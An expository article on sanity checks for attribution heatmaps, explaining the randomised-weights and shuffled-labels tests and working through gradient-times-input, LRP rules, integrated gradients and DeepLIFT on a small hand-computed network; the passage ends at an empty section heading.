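# Sanity checks for attribution heatmaps: do they show what a network has learned?

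## What a heatmap claims and what a sanity check can test

An attribution heatmap is a picture of how much each part of an input contributed to a neural network's output. For a photograph that the network labels as a bird, an attribution method gives every pixel a score, and software colours the pixels by score, so the bird's head may appear bright and the sky dark. Many papers call these pictures saliency maps. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presented them for a classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs, and later researchers have proposed using them to debug models or to show a doctor which part of a scan led to a prediction. A sanity check tests the attribution method by changing something the map should depend on, usually the network's learned weights, and measuring whether the map changes too.

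The best-known argument for running such checks starts from an edge detector, a classical routine that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using training data or a network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared an edge detector's output for three photographs with heatmaps that several published methods produced for Inception v3, a widely used image classifier. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly like the edge pictures, especially those from guided backpropagation. The edges also fell on parts of the image that a person would think relevant to the class. For example, most people expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird's outline, which is full of edges, so a viewer can easily mistake the outline for the basis for the network's classification.

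If a heatmap highlights the background of an image instead of the bird, either the method has failed or it has correctly exposed a network that relies on backgrounds. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook from the University of Tübingen, that visual inspection cannot tell these cases apart. The viewer sees the image and the label but not the computation. There is also no correct map to compare with, since anyone who had one would already have the explanation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) faced the same difficulty in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and turned to axioms, properties that any acceptable method should have. Adebayo and colleagues instead relied on experiments, which they performed on the network.

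### The network and its maps

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write a network of $m$ layers as

$$f(x) = W^m\,\phi\big(W^{m-1}\,\phi(\cdots\phi(W^1x+b^1)\cdots)+b^{m-1}\big)+b^m$$

Here $x$ is the input, a list of $d$ features such as pixel values. Each $W^l$ is a matrix of weights, each $b^l$ is a list of constants called biases, and $\phi$ is a non-linear function that acts on each unit of a layer separately. The networks in this literature mostly use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\phi(z)=\max(z,0)$, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, fit the same formula if we rearrange the image into columns.

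The weights and biases start as random numbers, and training adjusts them until the outputs match the labels on the training data. Training usually leaves the architecture (the number of layers, the filter sizes, the choice of ReLU) unchanged. An untrained network therefore has the same architecture as a trained one but has learned nothing, which makes it useful for comparison.

For each class $c$, the last layer gives a raw score, the logit $S_c$. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, $P_c = \exp S_c/\sum_j \exp S_j$. Heatmaps usually explain the logit. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the logit when they generated images typical of a class, because the probability of one class also rises when the scores of the others fall.

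An attribution map is a list of $d$ scores, one per feature, for one network, one input and one chosen output. Wang and colleagues note that a single output value must be divided among these $d$ unknown scores, so infinitely many maps would add up correctly. Each method uses its own rule to produce one of them.

The plain gradient is the derivative of the logit with respect to each feature:

$$E(x)=\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

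The reasoning behind it comes from linear models. If $S_c=w\cdot x+b$, the weights $w$ show how much each feature matters, and a deep network behaves almost like a linear model close to a given input. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and kept the largest across each pixel's colour channels.

The gradient can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, though the feature is responsible for the entire output. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a reference input $x'$, often a black image, to the actual input:

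$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with $x'=0$, this gives a score of 1. In general the scores sum to $S_c(x)-S_c(x')$, a property called completeness.

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient with an altered rule at every ReLU. If $z$ is the value that entered the unit on the forward pass and $R_{\text{out}}$ the signal that reaches it on the way back, the unit passes on

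$$R_{\text{in}}=\mathbf 1[z>0]\;\mathbf 1[R_{\text{out}}>0]\;R_{\text{out}}$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The ordinary gradient has only the condition on $z$; guided backpropagation also throws away negative signals.

Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient over the $Z$ positions of each channel $A^k$ of that layer and uses the averages to weight the channels, which gives a coarse map:

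$$\alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big)$$

Three more methods come up later. Gradient-times-input multiplies each feature's derivative by the feature's value. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the logit's value back through the layers, dividing it at each unit among that unit's inputs. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the output falls.

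### Three readings of one picture

When a heatmap highlights the beak in the bird photograph, the weakest conclusion a user can draw is that the map depends on the network's weights, so different weights in the same architecture would have produced a different map. A stronger conclusion is that the map depends on what the network learned from its data, meaning the connection between pictures of birds and the label "bird". Most users probably go further and assume that the beak pixels drive the output, so that changing them would change the logit.

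That strongest property is usually called faithfulness, and definitions of it vary a good deal. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a fairly exact one. For a stated family of interventions on the input, the scores must predict each intervention's effect on the output within a stated tolerance. The network must also have been trained on inputs altered in that way.

The randomised-weights test, known in the literature as the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT), checks whether a heatmap depends on the network's weights. An experimenter replaces some or all of the weights with random numbers and compares the maps before and after. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recasts this comparison as a statistical hypothesis test, with the randomised network as the null hypothesis. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in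 an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and used a standard analysis to find brain regions that seemed to predict emotions. The paper lists feature attribution among the interpretability methods that return plausible results for random networks. It calls correcting this error "a low bar", which seems right, because a result can differ clearly from a random network's while several incompatible explanations still fit it equally well.

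Testing whether a map depends on the data requires a different comparison. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, trained a second network on them until it exceeded 95 per cent accuracy on its training set, and compared its maps with those of the network trained on true labels. The second network has memorised its examples and does no better than guessing on new ones, so its weights, though far from random, encode no general link between images and labels. If the map for a CT scan is the same when a network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses. Experimenters can also change the task so that they know in advance which features the network must use.

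For a fixed image and architecture, the training labels can affect the heatmap only through the weights, so a heatmap that doesn't depend on the weights can't depend on the labels either. But a heatmap can depend on the weights without depending on the labels, since it might reflect only the general-purpose filters that any training produces, regardless of which label went with which image.

Testing faithfulness requires altered inputs. In the common version, remove-and-classify, the experimenter deletes pixels in order of their scores, typically by painting them grey, and measures how quickly accuracy drops. A steep drop suggests that the map ranked the important pixels first. But a photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in the training set, and the network may be reacting to the holes. Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce a case in which a standard classifier, ResNet-50, labelled a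 partly blanked photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle". The definition above therefore requires training to have covered the alterations.

A faulty attribution method can do as well as the gradient on randomization tests and still fail a test that alters the input. Suppose $S=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with weights 3 and 0 and both features equal to 1. The gradient map is (3, 0). A faulty method that returns the weights in the wrong order gives (0, 3), which assigns all the credit to a feature that doesn't affect the output. Under new random weights, the faulty map changes by exactly as much as the gradient map. It would also follow the weights just as closely after retraining on shuffled labels. Altering the input reveals the fault, because setting $x_1$ to zero takes the output from 3 to 0, while setting $x_2$ to zero doesn't change it.

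Many studies also compare the maps that two methods produce for the same image. This comparison doesn't change the weights, labels, or input, so by itself it tests none of the three readings. Two maps may match because their formulas are nearly the same, in which case the second map adds no evidence. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy of attribution methods, that two methods with different reference inputs or different definitions of an absent feature compute different quantities, so their disagreement reflects those choices and not the network.

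### What failing and passing mean

A sanity check tests a necessary condition. An edge detector fails the randomised-weights test, so its pictures should not be used as explanations of a network. The faulty method of the toy case passes. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that pure noise passes too. The usual way of scoring the test rewards low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and two unrelated maps of random noise have almost none. A method that ignored both network and image and drew fresh random numbers would therefore score near the top. Sarpong and Commey still treat the randomised-weights and shuffled-labels checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and remain useless for the job at hand.

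How much a failed sanity check counts against a heatmap method depends on what the experimenter expected to see. The map of an untrained network may legitimately contain some information, because even random filters preserve something about the image. Mucsányi and colleagues cite a convolutional network with random weights that, with a trained linear layer on top, reached about 4 per cent accuracy on the thousand classes of ImageNet, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. It is therefore reasonable to require only that the map differ noticeably from the trained network's, though people can disagree about how much difference is enough.

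A harder dispute is whether failing the randomisation test shows that a method ignores the weights. Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation does poorly under randomisation, yet it and several LRP variants clearly outperformed the plain gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients in an occlusion test of faithfulness. They attribute the discrepancy to the randomised-weights test, which they argue favours noisy maps and penalises methods for showing structure that survives in a partly randomised network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) traces some of the failures in the 2018 experiments to the tasks used. It is also possible that the randomisation and occlusion results are both sound. If an object's edges matter to a classifier, an edge-like map will do well under occlusion without depending much on the weights. Either way,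 good occlusion scores would not make guided backpropagation suitable for showing how two trained networks differ.

That last judgement follows a rule that Adebayo and colleagues set out in 2018. Every explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave the method's output the same. An edge detector, for example, is invariant to any change in the network. If a method has an invariance that is incompatible with a task, the user can reject it for that task. Debugging a model depends on its weights, so a method that is invariant to them cannot help. Adebayo and colleagues allow that the same invariance might do no harm when the question is only about the architecture.

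A heatmap should sometimes stay the same when a network's weights change. Sundararajan and colleagues require "implementation invariance", meaning that two networks that give equal outputs for every input should get identical maps, however different their weights. For example, doubling the weights and bias going into a ReLU unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's function unchanged, so the map should not change either. Randomising weights is a useful test because it normally changes the function too. Where it barely does so, a stable map is not a fault. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, whose shortcut connections carry signals past each layer, the logits before and after remained significantly correlated.

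*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease detection, applies the rule with some care. Some of its heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, and the check used 40 photographs from four apple classes. Similarity was measured by rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps order the pixels identically and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. After the classifier layer was randomised, SmoothGrad's maps still correlated at 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM's. When the last feature block was randomised too, SmoothGrad's correlation was 0.81, and it fell to 0.32 or below only after earlier blocks were also randomised. SmoothGrad had also pointed to the diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM, which would normally count in its favour. The study kept that result but warned readers to interpret it in light of SmoothGrad's partial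 failure of the check, because much of the map came from low-level image structure. That may not matter to a grower who only wants help spotting lesions, but it makes the result weak evidence that the classifier had learned to look at them.

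## Computing gradient-times-input and LRP, and when they are the same map

In networks built from ReLUs, the simplest form of LRP gives exactly the same map as gradient-times-input, even though LRP divides up the logit layer by layer and gradient-times-input takes a derivative. A study that runs both on such a network has therefore tested one method twice. Other forms of LRP give different maps, and some of them turn evidence against a class into evidence for it.

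A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one logit is small enough to work by hand:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad S=2h_1+h_2$$

For the input $(2,1)$ the hidden units take the values 1 and 3, and the logit is 5.

### Gradient-times-input

Gradient-times-input gives feature $i$ the score

$$A_i(x)=x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

To compute gradient-times-input, the experimenter runs the network forward, selects one logit, computes its gradient with respect to the input, and multiplies the gradient and input entry by entry. A colour image yields three scores per pixel, one for each channel. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, added these three scores. For text, they added the scores across each word's embedding, the list of numbers that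 represents the word inside the network.

In the small network both hidden units are active at $(2,1)$, so for nearby inputs the logit is $2(x_1-x_2)+(x_1+x_2)=3x_1-x_2$. The gradient is $(3,-1)$, and multiplying it elementwise by the input gives the map $(6,-1)$. The scores add up to the logit, which is 5. The second score is negative because $x_2$ lowers the logit, and setting $x_2$ to zero raises the logit to 6.

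Multiplying the gradient by the input changes what the map measures. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a forecast of the capital that two investments will produce, $C=1.05x_1+10x_2$. The gradient, $(1.05, 10)$, shows that an extra dollar adds far more in the second investment, which is useful for deciding where to invest next. Gradient-times-input shows how much of the final capital comes from each investment. If the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, it attributes 105,000 dollars to the first and only 10,000 to the second.

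Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, treat the product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the feature were set to zero. The estimate can be wrong when the change in the feature is large. In the small network, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the logit by 4, not the estimated 6, because the first hidden unit switches off before $x_1$ reaches zero.

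Which pixels have the value zero also depends on how the experimenter scaled the input. In *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks*, Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) scaled handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset from 0 to 1, so a black background pixel scores zero whatever the gradient is. Ancona and colleagues scaled the same digits from −1 to 1, with the background at −1, so the background could receive a nonzero score. Kindermans and colleagues thought the zeros in the input partly explained why their maps were crisp, and found that the maps deteriorated as they added noise to the images.

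### Dividing the logit layer by layer

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The procedure starts at the output. The unit for the chosen class receives a relevance equal to its own value, $R_c=S_c$, and every other output unit receives zero. Each unit then distributes its relevance among its inputs, and a unit that feeds several others adds up what it receives from them. The total should stay the same from layer to layer, which is LRP's conservation property:

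$$S_c=\dots=\sum_k R_k=\sum_j R_j=\dots=\sum_i R_i$$

Conservation doesn't determine how large each share should be. Bach and colleagues show this with a linear classifier whose output they divide according to the absolute size of each feature's contribution. The shares sum to the output, but they all have the same sign as the output, so no feature can be shown as evidence against it. They therefore present LRP as a set of constraints that many formulas satisfy, and a user has to choose one.

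The basic choice is LRP-0, which Kindermans and colleagues call the z-rule. Let unit $k$ receive activations $a_j$ through weights $w_{jk}$, with bias $b_k$, so that its value before the ReLU is $z_k=\sum_j a_jw_{jk}+b_k$. Each input gets a share proportional to its signed contribution $a_jw_{jk}$:

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_jw_{jk}}{z_k}\,R_k$$

In the small network, the output unit has relevance 5. The hidden units contribute 2 and 3 to the output, so they receive those amounts as relevance. The first hidden unit has $z=1$, made up of 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$. It passes $\tfrac{2}{1}\times2=4$ to $x_1$ and $\tfrac{-1}{1}\times2=-2$ to $x_2$. The second has $z=3$, made up of 2 from $x_1$ and 1 from $x_2$, and passes back the same amounts. The totals are $4+2=6$ for $x_1$ and $-2+1=-1$ for $x_2$, which is the same map as before.

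### Why there are other rules

When the contributions to a unit nearly cancel, LRP-0 splits the unit's relevance into opposing shares that are much larger than the relevance itself. At the input $(1.01,1)$, for example, the first hidden unit has the value 0.01 and adds only 0.02 to the logit, yet it passes 2.02 to $x_1$ and −2 to $x_2$. A large network has many such units, and their shares can make the map look noisy.

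The epsilon rule damps them by adding a small positive number $\varepsilon$ to the size of the denominator:

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_jw_{jk}}{z_k+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the nearly cancelled unit passes on only an eleventh as much relevance as before. But adding $\varepsilon$ also loses relevance. At the original input, using $\varepsilon=1$ in the hidden layer gives $(3.5,-0.25)$, which sums to 3.25 instead of 5. The first hidden unit, whose inputs conflict, loses half its relevance, and the second loses a quarter. Bach and colleagues point out that a very large $\varepsilon$ absorbs all the relevance. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification Tasks*, a 2021 review, presents this selective loss as an advantage, since mainly the stronger connections still receive relevance.

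The gamma rule favours positive weights instead. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), a study on debugging image classifiers, gives it as

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_j(w_{jk}+\gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_i a_i(w_{ik}+\gamma w_{ik}^+)}\,R_k$$

where $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With $\gamma=0$ this is LRP-0 (leaving biases aside). As $\gamma$ grows, negative contributions lose influence. In the hidden layer of the small network the second feature's score works out as $1-2/(1+2\gamma)$. It is −1 at $\gamma=0$, reaches zero at $\gamma=0.5$, and is positive from there on. So a smoothing parameter that a user might set by eye decides whether the map shows $x_2$ as evidence for or against the class.

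The alpha-beta rule separates the two kinds of contribution before dividing:

$$R_j=\sum_k\left(\alpha\frac{(a_jw_{jk})^+}{\sum_i(a_iw_{ik})^+}-\beta\frac{(a_jw_{jk})^-}{\sum_i(a_iw_{ik})^-}\right)R_k,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1$$

Terms within each sum have the same sign, so cancellation can't bring the denominators close to zero, even without an $\varepsilon$. Bach and colleagues designed the rule to stabilise the calculation without losing relevance, and to let the user set the weight of negative evidence. They wrote it with a plus sign and the condition $\alpha+\beta=1$, whereas the form above follows *EVO-LRP* (2025), which tunes LRP rules by evolutionary search. The popular setting $\alpha=2,\beta=1$ therefore corresponds to $\alpha=2,\beta=-1$ in the original paper. Software needs a special case for units with no negative contributions. Their second fraction is zero over zero, and if a program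 sets it to zero, $\alpha=2$ doubles the unit's relevance.

Setting $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ gives the z+ rule, which ignores negative contributions. The first hidden unit of the small network now passes all of its 2 to $x_1$, while the second still passes 2 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. The resulting map, $(4,1)$, sums to 5, so conservation holds. But the second feature now appears as evidence for the class instead of against it, even though removing that feature raises the logit.

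The z+ rule can still be useful in practice. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) found that $\alpha=2,\beta=1$ worked well on CaffeNet, while z+ was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. Ancona and colleagues object to the assumption behind purely positive maps. When they removed pixels with negative scores from a digit image, the output went up, as it should if those pixels were evidence against the class. A purely positive map cannot show what counted against the prediction, though a user who mainly wants to locate an object may accept that loss. The z+ rule also behaves oddly when an experimenter randomises the upper layers.

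Most recent applications use a composite, meaning different rules in different layers. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* used epsilon near the output, gamma in the middle, and a rule for bounded pixel values near the input. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) justifies using gamma in the lower layers because they are close to the final heatmap, which should be smooth enough for a person to read. One composite in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) applied epsilon to the last three layers and z+ to the rest. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used epsilon, with $\varepsilon$ as large as 1, in the final classification layer and alpha-beta in the convolutional layers.

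*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* says the main drawback of the modified rules is that these choices must be adjusted for each dataset, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) asks users to justify the rule they select for each layer. Readers of a published check should at least be able to find out which rules the experimenters used, because "LRP" alone could mean $(6,-1)$ or $(4,1)$.

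### Why LRP-0 equals gradient-times-input

It is no accident that LRP-0 reproduced the gradient-times-input map. Shrikumar and colleagues and Kindermans and colleagues each proved in 2016 that it must do so in ReLU networks. The proof shows that, in every layer,

$$R_j=a_j\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_j}$$

At the top this is true by definition, because LRP starts with $R_c=S_c$ and the derivative of $S_c$ with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose it is true for the units $k$ of one layer. Substituting it into the LRP-0 rule gives, for the layer below,

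$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_jw_{jk}}{z_k}\,a_k\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_k}=a_j\sum_k w_{jk}\,\frac{a_k}{z_k}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_k}$$

For a ReLU, $a_k/z_k$ is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when $z_k$ is negative. Those are also the two values of the ReLU's derivative, $\partial a_k/\partial z_k$. The sum on the right is therefore the ordinary chain rule for $\partial S_c/\partial a_j$, and the claim holds for the lower layer too. Repeating the step down to the input, where $a_i=x_i$, gives $R_i=x_i\,\partial S_c/\partial x_i$. (A unit with $z_k$ exactly zero counts as inactive.)

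Kindermans and colleagues include max-pooling, an operation that passes on only the largest of several activations. LRP gives all the relevance to the largest activation, and backpropagation sends the whole gradient there too. They also explain that with every ReLU fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function of its input, and LRP-0 computes each term of that function. In the small example, the function is $3x_1-x_2$.

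The identity explains why the near-cancelling unit did no harm in exact arithmetic. Its ratio $a_jw_{jk}/z_k$ was about 100, but its relevance was correspondingly small. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend computing the gradient product directly, because this gives the epsilon rule's limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero without dividing by a tiny number.

The proof depends on several conditions:

- **The activation function.** Shrikumar and colleagues state the result for piecewise linear activations, but that is too broad. Each piece must lie on a line through the origin, as with ReLU and its leaky variants. A ReLU capped at 6 is piecewise linear, yet at $z=12$ its ratio $a/z$ is 0.5 and its derivative is 0.
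- **The starting value.** LRP scales with whatever relevance it starts from. If a program starts from 1 instead of the logit, the small network's map becomes $(1.2,-0.2)$, which has the same pattern. For a class with a negative logit, though, starting from 1 reverses every sign relative to gradient-times-input. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) accordingly describes the two methods as equivalent "within a scaling factor".
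- **The rule.** LRP-0 must apply in every layer. A composite, or an $\varepsilon$ that is large compared with the units' values, breaks the identity.

LRP-0 can fail badly with other activation functions. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, equals about 0.5 when $z$ is near zero, so at $z=0.01$ the ratio $a/z$ is about 50 while the derivative is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST with sigmoid activations and with softplus, a smoothed ReLU that is also positive at zero. The networks classified 98.6 and 98.8 per cent of test digits correctly, but LRP with the epsilon rule concentrated the scores on a few pixels and failed to give meaningful maps. Ancona and colleagues suspect the cause is the ratio $a/z$, which grows without bound as $z$ approaches zero. The proof doesn't cover layers that multiply activations together, such as the attention layers of language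 models, and these layers need their own rules.

### Where the bias's share goes

If we add a bias of 1 to the first hidden unit, it becomes $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+1)$. At $(2,1)$ its value is now 2, and the logit is 7. The gradient hasn't changed, so gradient-times-input still gives $(6,-1)$, which sums to 5.

Under LRP-0 the first hidden unit receives a relevance of 4. Its value of 2 is the sum of 2 from $x_1$, −1 from $x_2$ and 1 from the bias. If the bias keeps its share of the relevance, which is 2, the unit passes 4 to $x_1$ and −2 to $x_2$. Adding the second unit's contributions of 2 and 1 gives $(6,-1)$ again. Relevance is conserved once the bias is included, since $6-1+2=7$.

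If the program instead leaves the bias out of the denominator, the remaining contributions, 2 and −1, sum to 1, so the unit passes 8 to $x_1$ and −4 to $x_2$. The map becomes $(10,-3)$. It sums to the full logit of 7, but it no longer equals gradient-times-input, and both scores are exaggerated because they include the bias's share, which neither feature contributed. Bach and colleagues also allow users to redistribute that share among the inputs. If the two features split it equally, the map is $(7,0)$, which no longer shows any evidence against the class.

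Leaving out the bias can also make the program divide by zero. This happens at the input $(1,1)$, where the contributions to the first unit sum to zero but its bias keeps it active.

Published formulas differ on whether the LRP denominator includes the bias. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) includes it, which gives the gradient-times-input map, while the formula in *EVO-LRP* shows only the weighted activations. A user can check a program by computing LRP-0 and gradient-times-input for the same image. If the maps differ by more than rounding error in a ReLU network, the treatment of biases is a good first thing to check. Batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts activations, needs the same care because its shift acts as a bias even when the convolutions have none.

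LRP-0 equals gradient-times-input in ReLU networks even when they have biases, as long as the biases keep their shares of the relevance. The literature often states a stricter condition, as Adebayo and colleagues and Sarpong and Commey do when they describe the equivalence as holding for ReLU networks without biases. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT match gradient-times-input only when the network has no biases.

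### Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

Multiplying the input of a ReLU network with no biases by a positive number $\alpha$ also multiplies every activation by $\alpha$, layer by layer up to the logit, so no unit switches on or off. The gradient is therefore the same at every point on the straight line from zero to $x$, and the average that integrated gradients takes along this line equals the gradient at $x$. This makes integrated gradients with a zero reference input the same as gradient-times-input.

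DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with the activation that the unit has on a reference input, and distributes the difference. Its original version for activation functions is the Rescale rule. Ancona and colleagues showed that gradient-times-input, LRP-0 and DeepLIFT Rescale all follow the same chain rule through the weights. They differ in the factor $g$ that they apply at each activation function $f$. If $z$ is the unit's value before activation and $\bar z$ its value on the reference input, the factors are

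$$g_{\text{grad}}=f'(z),\qquad g_{\text{LRP}}=\frac{f(z)}{z},\qquad g_{\text{DeepLIFT}}=\frac{f(z)-f(\bar z)}{z-\bar z}$$

DeepLIFT finally multiplies the result by $x-\bar x$, the difference between the input and the reference input, where the other two multiply by $x$. If the network has no biases and $f(0)=0$, a zero reference input makes every $\bar z$ zero. The DeepLIFT factor then reduces to $f(z)/z$, so DeepLIFT and LRP-0 give the same map. If $f$ is a ReLU, both factors equal the gradient factor, and all four methods give the same map.

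With tanh, an S-shaped function that passes through the origin, only DeepLIFT and LRP-0 have to coincide. At $z=2$ both use a factor of about 0.48, while the gradient is about 0.07.

A bias can make the four methods disagree. If the first hidden unit of the small network has a bias of −0.5, the logit at $(2,1)$ is 4, and gradient-times-input and LRP-0 still give $(6,-1)$. But on the path from zero to the input, that unit is off for the first half and on for the second. The gradient is $(1,1)$ and then $(3,-1)$, with an average of $(2,0)$, so integrated gradients gives $(4,0)$. DeepLIFT's factor for the unit is $(0.5-0)/(0.5+0.5)=0.5$, so it also gives $(4,0)$. With the earlier bias of +1, the unit stays on for the whole path, and all four methods give $(6,-1)$.

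Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT matched here because the network has only one hidden layer. As the input moves in a straight line, so does each hidden unit's $z$, and the unit's average derivative is therefore exactly DeepLIFT's factor. In deeper networks, DeepLIFT only approximates integrated gradients. Ancona and colleagues found the approximation very close in most of their experiments, but it broke down in a recurrent network whose gates multiply activations.

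DeepLIFT and gradient-times-input can give substantially different attributions. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network whose only ReLU outputs 2 on the zero reference input but is off at the input $(-1,-1)$. The gradient there is zero, so gradient-times-input assigns zero to both features. But the network's output has fallen from 0.5 on the reference to 0.1, and DeepLIFT assigns a third of that fall to the first feature and two thirds to the second. They also trained a network to recognise DNA sequences containing two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they plotted, DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns, while gradient-times-input missed GATA. Yet the tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) describes DeepLIFT Rescale as equivalent to gradient-times-input without giving any conditions.

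Biases also matter in a randomised-weights test, because many initialisation schemes set them to zero. Four methods that differ on a trained network may then coincide exactly on the untrained one. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3, they drew new random biases as well as new weights.

### Linear models, and a slip in the 2018 paper

If the whole model is linear, $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, more methods give the same map. Gradient-times-input, LRP-0 with the bias keeping its share of the relevance, and integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with a zero reference input all assign $w_ix_i$ to feature $i$. Occlusion that sets one feature at a time to zero does too, because removing feature $i$ lowers the output by exactly $w_ix_i$. In the small bias-free ReLU network, however, this kind of occlusion gives $(4,-1)$, while the other four methods give $(6,-1)$.

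Some trained networks behave almost linearly. Ancona and colleagues trained a shallow network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with 87.3 per cent test accuracy. They removed random sets of words and correlated the change in output with the sum of those words' scores. All five attribution methods gave the same results, with correlations at or near the maximum for almost every set size. A word's contribution evidently depended little on the other words in the review.

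The linear case also exposes an error in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Adebayo and colleagues derive the integrated-gradients map of a linear model as $(x-x')\odot w/2$, where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication and $x'$ is the reference input. The correct result has no factor of one half:

$$\mathrm{IG}(x)=(x-x')\odot\int_0^1 w\,d\alpha=(x-x')\odot w$$

Their integral contains $w\alpha$ where it should contain $w$. The mistake is easy to make because differentiating $f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))$ with respect to the original $x$ does produce an extra $\alpha$. But integrated gradients uses the network's gradient at the intermediate point, which for a linear model is always $w$. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the change in output, which is 6 for $f(x)=3x$ with $x=2$ and a zero reference. The correct formula gives 6, but the printed one gives 3. The error doesn't affect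 their experimental findings, and normalising the maps would remove a constant factor anyway.

The table lists the cases in which methods must produce the same map. "LRP-0" means applying the LRP-0 rule in every layer, starting from the logit, without redistributing the biases' shares of the relevance. None of the networks multiplies activations together.

| Network | Reference input | Methods that must give the same map |
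|---|---|---|
| ReLU, with or without biases | Not needed | Gradient-times-input, LRP-0 |
| ReLU, no biases | Zero | Gradient-times-input, LRP-0, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale |
| No biases, other activations with $f(0)=0$, such as tanh | Zero | LRP-0, DeepLIFT Rescale |
| One hidden layer and a linear output, with or without biases | Any, if both methods use the same one | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale |
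| Linear model, with or without a bias | Zero | Gradient-times-input, LRP-0, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale, one-feature occlusion |

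## Running the randomised-weights test

The randomised-weights test compares a network's heatmaps before and after random numbers replace its learned weights. Running it requires about half a dozen choices, which vary between published studies. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and concluded that the field lacks standardised protocols.

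The two-input network from the previous section is small enough to test by hand. At the input $(2,1)$ its logit was $S=2h_1+h_2=5$, and gradient-times-input gave the map $(6,-1)$. Suppose the experimenter replaces the output weights 2 and 1 with the random draws −1 and 0.5. The hidden units still have the values 1 and 3, so the logit becomes 0.5 and the map becomes $(-1,1.5)$. Next the experimenter redraws the hidden layer as well, and gets

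$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x_1-2x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-0.5x_2)$$

The hidden values are now 0 and 1.5, the logit is 0.75, and the map is $(1,-0.25)$. Dividing each map by its largest absolute score gives the sequence $(1,-0.17)$, $(-0.67,1)$, $(1,-0.25)$. The map changed completely after the first step and then, by chance, almost returned to the original, although no learned weight was left. This happens often with two features. It is much less likely with thousands of pixels, but a single random draw can still give a misleading result.

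### What to hold fixed

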